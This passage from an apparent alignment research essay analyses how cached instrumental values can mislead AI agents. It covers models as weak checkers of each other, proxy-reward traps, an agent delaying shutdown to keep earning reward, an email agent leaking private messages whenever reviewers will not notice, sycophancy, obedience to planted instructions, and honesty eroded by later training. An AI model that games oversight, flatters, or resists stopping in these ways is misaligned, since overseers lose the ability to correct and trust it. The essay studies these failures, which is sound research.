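Having a different company's model check the work helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard examined in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more alike as models became more capable, so better models may not make better checkers.

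*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of three models on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while correlations among human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If each forecaster's errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, then averaging $k$ forecasts leaves a variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

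With $\rho = 0.77$, averaging three models removes only about 15% of the variance. Averaging three people with $\rho = 0.2$ removes about 53%.

Voting can lower accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but models that got a question wrong tended to give the same wrong answer.

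Still, some variety is much better than none. When Ron and colleagues let three of their programs vote, the average number of failures fell by two-thirds, from 387 per million to 131, though it would have fallen below one if the programs had failed independently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They measured how similar two models' writing was by compressing their answers together. The least similar pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum).

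All of this evidence concerns wrong answers, forecasts and faulty programs. Nobody seems to have measured whether models from different companies share stored values for resources or survival. Companies probably train their models on similar kinds of exercises, so it would be unwise to assume that the models don't share these values.

### Search makes rare errors common

An agent that looks for the highest-scoring plan can also turn a rare error into a common one. Suppose a stored value misjudges one plan in 10,000, and rates each of these bad plans above every good one. An agent that picks a plan at random gets a bad one 0.01% of the time. If it considers $n$ random plans and takes the one with the highest rating, it gets a bad one with probability

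$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n$$

If a stored value has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of misleading an agent about each plan, the chance that it misleads the agent about at least one is 0.1% for ten plans, about 10% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. An agent that considers more plans is therefore misled more often, although its stored value hasn't changed.

The example depends on the stored value overrating some plans. If it underrated the bad plans instead, a wider search would avoid them. An agent could also use the stored value only to draw up a shortlist, then work out what each of those plans would lead to. That should catch many of the errors, although the agent would have to do some of the planning it had been able to skip.

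### What happens when a means earns a reward

So far the agent has kept its real goal, and errors in the stored value have only misled it about how to reach that goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that the outcome can be much worse if a value becomes part of the agent's reward.

Their world has three states, with true rewards of 0 in the common state, −1 at the means (the halfway state) and $M$ at the end. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. At the means, the agent can stay indefinitely or move on to the end, which leads back to the common state.

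The value of a state is the reward the agent can expect from there on, compared with the best possible average $r_*$:

$$V_*(s) = \lim_{\gamma \to 1}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r(S_t) - r_*\big) \,\middle|\, S_0 = s\right]$$

Subtracting $r_*$ keeps the sum finite as the discount $\gamma$ approaches 1. A proxy reward $\hat r$ *conflates* reward and value if

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

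for some $c > 0$, some $k$, and some $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. Multiplying a reward by $c$ or adding $k$ doesn't change which behaviour is best, so the important number is $\beta$, the degree of conflation. At $\beta = 1$, the agent's reward for being in a state is that state's entire value.

By the theorem, any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to complete failure if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. An agent that maximizes its average proxy reward then earns an average true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

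Suppose $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 for being at the means. Values have no natural zero, so the table sets the common state's value to 0.

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 18.63 | 1 |
| End | 20 | 19.81 | 20 |

A full round again takes 102 steps on average. Each round earns a true reward of 19, or about 0.186 per step, and a proxy reward of 21, or about 0.206 per step. Staying at the means earns a proxy reward of 1 per step, nearly five times as much, so an agent that maximizes the proxy stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step.

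The proxy in this example has a degree of conflation of about 0.10, and less would have been enough. Staying at the means becomes the best choice once the proxy reward there exceeds 0.198, which corresponds to a degree of about 0.06. When $M$ is large and $\epsilon$ is small, the threshold is roughly

$$\beta > \epsilon + \frac{1}{M}$$

The proxy must outweigh the true penalty for being at the means, which requires a degree of $1/M$, and also exceed the average reward from completing rounds, which requires a further $\epsilon$. With $M = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, a degree of about 0.002 is enough.

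Storing the value of the means doesn't cause this failure by itself. An agent at the means that uses the values in the table only to compare where its actions lead will move, because staying leads to a state worth 18.63 and moving leads to one worth 19.81. It gets stuck only if it treats being at the means as a reward in its own right, which is close to terminalization. The theorem shows how bad that change could be, but not how often it happens.

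Marklund and colleagues identify one way that reward learning can conflate value with reward. Suppose people compare single moves by both the immediate reward and the value of the state each move leads to, while the learning system assumes they compare only immediate reward. With enough comparisons connecting all the states, the learned reward equals $V_*$ plus a constant, which is complete conflation. In their small world, this leads to the worst outcome whenever $M$ is a little above 1.

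### Two conditions and a toy world

The result holds only if rewarding states are hard to revisit and the agent can spend much of its time in a state with high value but poor reward.

Changing either feature can remove the failure. If the agent left the common state half the time, a round would take four steps and earn a proxy reward of about 5.25 per step, so the agent would earn less by staying at the means for 1 per step. If something forced the agent to leave the means after one step, it would have to continue to the end. And if the true reward at the means were only slightly below average, an agent that stayed there would waste a little time but do little harm.

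Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in a 2018 experiment on Atari games by Borja Ibarz and colleagues. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a reward learned from human judgements had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. It stayed at the top rung, where it kept receiving reward, whereas completing the level would have ended the game.

They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns it is good when a patient goes a minute without washing their hands. A cured patient leaves, so the therapist keeps asking for one-minute exercises and never attempts the longer ones that would cure the patient. A company would surely notice and fix this, but the therapist might then get stuck on some other step.

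Their shutdown example is odder. Suppose a person wants the system to shut down, and the system earns a small proxy reward for each step towards doing so. It could then avoid finishing the shutdown to keep collecting these rewards.

The proof covers only three states and uses a definition of conflation that Marklund and colleagues think is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. It also assumes that the agent has unlimited time, finds the best behaviour for its proxy, and gets the same reward each time it stays at the means. If that reward fell far enough with repeated visits, the agent would move on. With unlimited time the agent never reaches the end, but if its run lasted only ten steps from the means, it would earn the most proxy reward, a total of 29, by staying for nine steps and reaching the end on the tenth.

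### More practice gives more chances to learn

One reply to this concern is that an agent that uses a means often also gets the most chances to discover when it fails. If it fails once in every 10,000 uses, 400 uses will probably include no failures, but a million will include about 100. On this view, we should worry least about the common subgoals.

Practice may help an agent learn the real goal, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that practice alone doesn't guarantee it. If at most 1% of training cases distinguish a substitute goal from the real one, as with the surplus keys, training that stops within 0.01 of the best average score can accept an agent that pursues the substitute everywhere. A hundred exceptions in a million cases are only 0.01% of the total, so the agent could fail all of them and still be accepted. If 90% of cases in deployment distinguish the two goals, and pursuing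 the substitute lowers the score by more than 0.5 in each, the agent falls short of the best average score by more than 0.45. The theorem shows that training could accept this agent, but not that training will produce it.

Their other theorem is more encouraging. If training instead brings the agent within 0.01 of the best possible performance in its worst cases, then it falls short by at most 0.01 under any mixture of those cases. Looking for exceptions therefore protects better than repeating ordinary training tasks.

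This protection works only if developers can create the exceptions and score them correctly. Both are fairly easy for stop orders. Developers know what a stop order looks like, can write thousands of different ones, and can check whether the agent stopped. It is much harder to list all the occasions when an agent should have held fewer resources. So although errors that cluster on stop orders are dangerous, developers know where to look for them.

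### Reserves and insurance

Another reply is that the behaviour may not be an error. Gwern, the critic who compared spare computing power to insurance, argued in answer to Alexander Turner (turntrout) that an agent is useless if it gives up as soon as something requires slightly more resources than usual. Programmers likewise add checks to new code that usually catch nothing but occasionally prevent a disaster.

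Keeping some computing time in reserve can be prudent, but only up to a limit. Suppose the chance that a job needs more than $x$ extra units of computing time is $1/2^x$, each unit the job lacks causes a loss of 40, and each unit in reserve causes a loss of 1. The sixth unit has a 1-in-32 chance of being needed, so it prevents an average loss of 1.25 and is worth keeping. The seventh prevents an average loss of only about 0.63, so it isn't. A careful planner keeps six units and releases them when the job is done, while an agent with a stored value for computing time might keep six or sixty, and might hold on to them afterwards.

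Reserves that are sensible for each copy can also add up to too much. If 1,000 copies each keep six units, they hold 6,000 in total, although under these odds their jobs together need only 2,000 on average. A shared reserve could be smaller, unless all the jobs ran short at once.

### Managing instrumental goals

Willem Fourie, in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, thinks it is a mistake to treat instrumental goals as faults that engineers can remove. He uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity: if there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams. Similarly, an AI system given a long job where resources are scarce may need to acquire them to do the job. Other such behaviour arises by accident, when training, a user's request and the surroundings combine in unforeseen ways. Fourie recommends keeping these tendencies within bounds, for example by limiting what systems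 can do and how far ahead they plan.

Fourie's main argument is a good description of means that an agent works out from scratch. Such an agent has no need for bricks once it no longer wants a house. But a terminalized value would outlast the goal that made the means necessary, so the argument gives no reason to accept it as a normal part of pursuing a goal. Developers would still have reason to treat it as a fault and try to train it away.

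Part of his practical advice is useful in either case, because limiting what an agent can take reduces the harm from an error, whatever caused it. Shortening the agent's planning is a less dependable safeguard. With the proxy rewards in the table, an agent that always looked ten steps ahead would plan to stay at the means for now and move on at the last moment. It would make the same plan at every step, so it would never leave. In the simulations with worms and corridors, agents with short foresight were also among those that gained most from rewards for means. A developer who shortens an agent's planning may therefore be tempted to add such rewards to restore its performance, which could cause the same problem.

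### Resources, information and staying operational

The concern about resources is strongest when an agent can keep what it acquires between jobs and a larger surplus always raises its score. Holding resources is then much like staying at the means instead of going on to the goal, especially if the real goal rarely comes up. The concern grows if many copies of the agent draw on the same limited supply. It is much weaker if each job has a fixed budget that returns to a common pool at the end, because an agent that takes too much can't do so for long.

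Information is usually the least worrying subgoal for an agent to value. Reading a file leaves it there for everyone else, and an agent that has read it gains little by reading it again, so an overly curious agent will mostly waste time. The danger is greater when the agent has to break into something to get the information, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Their information-seeking looked planned rather than driven by a stored value, but a stored value could lead to similar damage if an agent had similar skills and few restrictions.

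Staying operational is the hardest case to judge. An agent can stay operational just by continuing its work, the stored value misleads it when it is ordered to stop, and a failure to stop can make any other fault more harmful. But current models mostly stop when clearly told to, and developers can easily add stop orders to training. The concern is therefore weak for a system that does short jobs, has practised stopping in many settings, and runs on machines that an operator can switch off without its cooperation. It is strong for a system that runs for months, has rarely had to stop, and controls the machines it runs on.

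## Whether the same process entrenches deference and honesty

A coding agent that practises on ten thousand exercises may never receive an order to stop, but it follows an instruction in each one. It does better when it correctly reports which tests failed, because the next step depends on that report. If the exercises allow questions, it also does better when it asks about unclear requests. If agents store whatever helps most often, deference and honesty should be among the first things they store.

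The formula for the amortization payoff gives the same result. Suppose following instructions matters in 95% of an agent's decisions and extra computing time matters in 5%, with everything else the same as for the warehouse robot. Over 1,000 decisions, storing the value of following instructions gains 8,970 units, compared with 330 for storing the value of computing time.

This could offset some of the danger from other stored values. An agent that wants spare servers but asks before taking them does little harm, and one that values staying switched on but stops when told is easy to switch off. But the payoff measures how much planning a stored value saves, not how much weight it has in a conflict. A commuter holds doors open for strangers far more often than she catches a plane, but when she is late for a flight she lets the door swing shut. An agent could likewise act on deference 950 times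 and on the value it places on staying switched on 50 times, and still keep running when told to stop.

A rule to ask when unsure also works only while the agent is unsure. Repetition tends to reduce uncertainty about a stored value, so an agent that has found extra servers useful a thousand times may no longer be unsure enough to ask.

### Deference that has cost nothing

In most training exercises, following the instruction also earns the highest score. Suppose an agent has stored a value $d$ for deferring and defers whenever $d$ is greater than $c$, the value it gives up by deferring. If $c$ never exceeds 0.5 in training, an agent with $d = 0.6$ and one with $d = 60$ behave identically. They behave differently only when an order requires giving up more, say $c = 4$. Honesty has the same problem, since an agent gives up little by telling a user that the tests passed when they did.

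Developers can add exercises that reward the agent for abandoning nearly finished work. In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of training can't be enough. In their view, reward can teach an agent only that breaking a norm brings a penalty, so the agent will break the norm whenever it stands to gain more than the penalty takes away. Training also applies the penalty only when somebody notices the violation.

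Their example is an email agent that negotiates deals and must never disclose its user's private messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that closing a stalled deal earns 10 points, a leak always closes it, and reviewers notice 20% of leaks. With a penalty of 30, a leak still earns 4 points on average. With a penalty of 60, it loses 2, so an agent that can't predict which leaks reviewers will notice should stop leaking. But an agent that can predict detection will leak only in the other 80% of cases and earn an average of 8 points per stalled deal. An agent that never leaks earns nothing from these deals. Training therefore favours good behaviour only where reviewers would notice bad behaviour.

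Baum and colleagues describe what training favours and don't claim that every trained agent turns out this way. They allow that something like a real constraint might form inside a network, although nothing in the reward selects for it. Caching is one way this might happen. They assume that the agent weighs gains against losses when it chooses, but an agent using a stored action skips this step. If stopping when told became as automatic as the professor's walk to his usual door, the agent might never consider a large gain from continuing. But stored actions depend on familiar settings, and the most important stop orders may come in unfamiliar ones.

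### Near substitutes

Training may also store something that only resembles honesty. Suppose the people who score an agent's answers are right on 97% of questions. An agent that tells them the truth and an agent that tells them what they already believe will give the same answers to those questions, but the second agent will score higher on the other 3%. This is worse than when the maze agent collected surplus keys. That mistake slightly reduced its reward, so further training could correct it, but here further training can reinforce the mistake.

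Alexander Turner used sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily, as an analogy for his argument about power. AI systems are trained to give answers that people approve of. Agreeing with someone often wins approval and is easy to discover, so training reinforces it in many tasks. Turner hypothesized that parts of the network come to prioritize echoing the user's beliefs as well as answering the question. If honesty becomes entrenched because it is often useful, agreement should become entrenched about as much for the same reason.

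In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it was too sycophantic. The company thought a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. This fits Turner's account, though one incident can't show what the model had stored.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, made a more controlled comparison at OpenAI. They generated conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and used them for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning. The model did significantly better than a comparison model on 7 of 10 representative evaluations when they rewarded the traits themselves, but on none when they used the same conversations to reward general helpfulness and instruction-following. Practice at being helpful therefore doesn't seem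 to add much honesty. However, the comparison model had also received plenty of ordinary training, which may already have stored whatever honesty such training can teach.

Deference also has a near substitute, which is obeying whoever wrote the last message. An agent that has only worked for one user at a time has had no reason to distinguish that writer from the person responsible. In the stop-request tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped even for messages that researchers had planted in its files. The more firmly training entrenches this obedience, the easier it is for a stranger to take control of the agent. To learn the difference, the agent needs exercises in which it should refuse an order because of who gave it.

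### Whether people cooperate by default

The closest human evidence concerns cooperation. In 2014, David Rand and colleagues proposed the social heuristics hypothesis, which says that people learn in daily life that cooperating benefits them, because they often meet the same people again and others can punish cheating. Cooperation then becomes a default that they carry into new situations, including anonymous one-off games where it costs them money.

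A default of cooperating could be worth storing. Suppose one encounter in ten is a one-off in which cooperating loses 1 unit, and working out whether an encounter is a one-off takes effort equivalent to losing 0.2 units. Someone who always cooperates loses an average of 0.1 units per encounter, so she does better than someone who stops to think each time. If three encounters in ten were one-offs, she would lose an average of 0.3 units and would do better to think.

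To test the hypothesis, researchers make people decide quickly, so they have to rely on what they have stored. In an experiment that Rand and two colleagues published in 2012, people in groups of four could contribute money to a common project. Those who had to decide quickly contributed 8.6 percentage points more than those who had to wait. *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2017) combined 21 new runs of this experiment and found a difference of −0.37 points. Among only the people who kept to the time limits, as in the original analysis, the difference was 10.37 points.

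The second figure is weaker support for the hypothesis than it looks, because leaving out people who answered too late can create a difference by itself. Under time pressure, 65.9% of people answered too late, whereas only 7.5% of those who had to wait answered too early. For example, if a third of people are quick deciders who contribute 70% whatever the time limit, and everyone else contributes 55%, both groups average 60%. Dropping everyone who answers too late would leave only the quick deciders in the group under pressure and raise its average to 70%, even though the time limit changed nobody's contribution.

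Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, report that improved tests support the hypothesis. Larger reviews are less favourable. Other researchers pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found that encouraging intuition raised cooperation by 2.19 points. Without six experiments that told people to rely on emotion over reason, the effect was about 1 point and not statistically significant. *Altruism, fast and slow?* covers 22 experiments on altruism with more than 12,000 people and finds an overall effect very close to zero.

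Some evidence suggests that the default is closer to self-protection. Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, found that people tended to act selfishly under extreme time pressure, which suggests that cooperating takes at least a little thought. Capraro (2024), in *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, concludes from a wider meta-analysis that intuition favours responses linked to self-preservation: people avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially when doing so is risky for themselves), and dislike getting less than others. These findings weaken the hope that stored cooperation will offset a stored value for survival. But people evolved to protect themselves for reasons unrelated to caching, so the findings may not carry over to AI agents.

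Even a real default might not last. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* describes evidence that people who play mostly with defectors gradually come to defect intuitively, while those who play with cooperators become more inclined to cooperate.

Planning can also override a good default. In Bear and Rand's evolutionary model, selection sometimes favours agents that cooperate by default and use deliberation to find the one-off games where they gain by defecting. It never favours agents that use deliberation to restrain a selfish impulse. An AI agent that has stored deference as a default might similarly get better at finding the occasions when it gains by disobeying.

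### When a norm becomes an end in itself

Some people keep following a norm even when those around them don't. Social scientists say that these people have internalized the norm, so that following it has become an end in itself. This amounts to the terminalization of a good disposition. But *How we learn social norms* suggests that people might instead store a norm as a belief about what most people do, or cache it as a temporary default for uncertain situations.

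In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, Gavrilets and Richerson (2017) simulated how the capacity to internalize norms could evolve. The simulated individuals decide whether to contribute to group projects and whether to punish those who don't. At first they care only about material payoffs, but those who can internalize norms also value following them. This capacity evolved under a wide range of conditions, and cooperation became "instinctive". It evolved much more easily when groups promoted punishing free riders, while promoting only contributions was ineffective. Most individuals usually internalized norms only partly. In some runs, a few would sacrifice almost anything for the group and a few others ignored norms completely.

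The result suggests that encouraging a useful behaviour may not entrench it unless someone also enforces it. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent would be training that penalizes disobedience as well as showing examples of obedience, although gradient descent may work quite differently from evolution.

A later model by Gavrilets, which *Modelling social norms* sets out in full, shows what internalizing a norm changes. Without its terms for pressure from peers, a person chooses the effort $x$ that maximizes

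$$u(x) = A_0\,\pi(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}A_1(x-y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}A_4(x-G)^2$$

Here $\pi$ is the material payoff, $y$ is the effort the person thinks is right, $G$ is the effort an authority promotes, and the $A$s are weights. Suppose $G$ is 10, each weight is 1, and each unit of effort costs 1. Someone with no norm of her own ($y = 0$) chooses an effort of 4.5, and someone who has internalized the authority's norm ($y = 10$) chooses 9.5. If the authority then goes away ($A_4 = 0$), the first person stops and the second continues at 9. If the cost of each unit also rises to 8, the second person's effort falls to 2.

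In this model, an internalized norm can sustain a behaviour without enforcement, but a large enough disadvantage can still outweigh the norm, much as Baum and colleagues would expect. *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas* (Gavrilets, 2021) predicts that a group's long-run behaviour depends largely on the balance between material payoffs and the values the authority promotes.

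The mathematics is the same if the authority promotes something harmful. *Authority matters* points out that norms can serve the powerful segments of a society instead of the whole. In *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, individuals also fight over what the group has produced, and groups that start out equal become cooperative but hierarchical. If an agent has internalized obedience to an authority and the wrong person takes the authority's place, the norm itself does not protect the agent.

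### Subgoals that leave room for others

In 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a different reason for optimism. They argued that instrumental goals are friendlier than terminal ones, because a means is useful only if pursuing it doesn't spoil the rest of the plan. A cook who needs eggs for a cake won't get them in a way that uses up the flour or wrecks the oven, because then she couldn't bake the cake.

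In a busy restaurant, the cook can extend this consideration to her colleagues, even without knowing what they are cooking, by not obstructing what most dishes need, such as clean pans and space on the stove. Since the strategy works for many different goals, Wentworth and Lorell consider it generally corrigible, meaning roughly that an agent following it would accommodate other people's purposes and corrections. They also ask whether an AI system needs a terminal goal at all, or could have this kind of goal at every level. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* makes the related point that a planner already has to shape its subgoals so that they don't interfere with its higher goals.

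Caching may remove this friendliness, because the cook's consideration for the oven and the pans comes from the plan, and a stored value for eggs can leave the plan out. Suppose that in 2% of cases a colleague needs the eggs more, and taking them then is a net loss of 3 units for the kitchen. Checking whether anyone needs them takes 0.3 units of effort each time, while skipping the check loses an average of only 0.06, so it is better to store the value of eggs without the condition that no one else needs them more. If a colleague needed the eggs more 20% of the time, skipping the check would lose an average of 0.6, and the condition would be worth keeping.

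So the saving that makes a value worth storing can also be a reason to drop the conditions that made the subgoal friendly. An agent that trains alone on one job at a time has little reason to learn those conditions. If many agents shared supplies during training, leaving enough for others would be a recurring subgoal, and its value could be worth storing, provided each agent's score counted the harm it did to the others.

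### Whether trained honesty survives later training

If training entrenches good dispositions, they should survive later training that rewards something else. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this by training their model to give bad medical advice. On two health evaluations, its scores fell almost as far as those of a comparison model. On three broader evaluations of its behaviour, its scores fell by an average of only about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the comparison model's fell by 0.36. But the comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge that the extra resistance might therefore come from more reinforcement learning of any kind.

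A fairer comparison used prompts that told the models to act as a bad medical adviser. These prompts lowered the average score of the model rewarded for good traits by about 0.12 points, compared with 0.25 for a model that had received the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. This is reasonable evidence that rewarding good traits makes them harder to dislodge, at least by prompting.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) applied more direct pressure in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They taught an open model a set of rules, including rules about honesty and avoiding harm, and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for breaking one of them. The model learned to break the rule in both settings they tried. In one, the earlier training slowed this learning, but by the end the model broke the rule nearly as often as the original model did after the same reinforcement learning. A version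 that had never learned that rule was slowed about as much, so the slowdown probably didn't come from the model having stored the rule.

Some of the earlier training lasted. The model's rate of lying barely rose in one setting, and in the other it still gamed its instructions less than the original model did on tasks unlike those in the new training. The rules also still affected its reasoning, but in nearly all its harmful answers, it first reasoned that they didn't cover the case. The original model did this only about a third of the time.

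Khursheed and colleagues also summarize earlier studies, which had mixed results. The effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly when a model received further training in other skills, but in another case a small fraction of conflicting examples erased what a model had learned. The kind of later training probably matters a great deal. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose on broader tests only in models that had learned to game their rewards.

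These results don't show whether good behaviour lasts longer when it has been useful in more kinds of task. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one model on good traits in many fields and another on health conversations alone, but they report how well the traits lasted for only the first model. An experimenter could adapt the test proposed for keys by training two copies of a model and rewarding honest reporting equally often in both, but in one kind of task for the first copy and across ten kinds for the second. The experimenter would then give both copies the same training in a new task that rewards false reports. If the second copy took longer to start lying but learned an unrelated skill as fast as the first, that would be good evidence that having many uses entrenches honesty.
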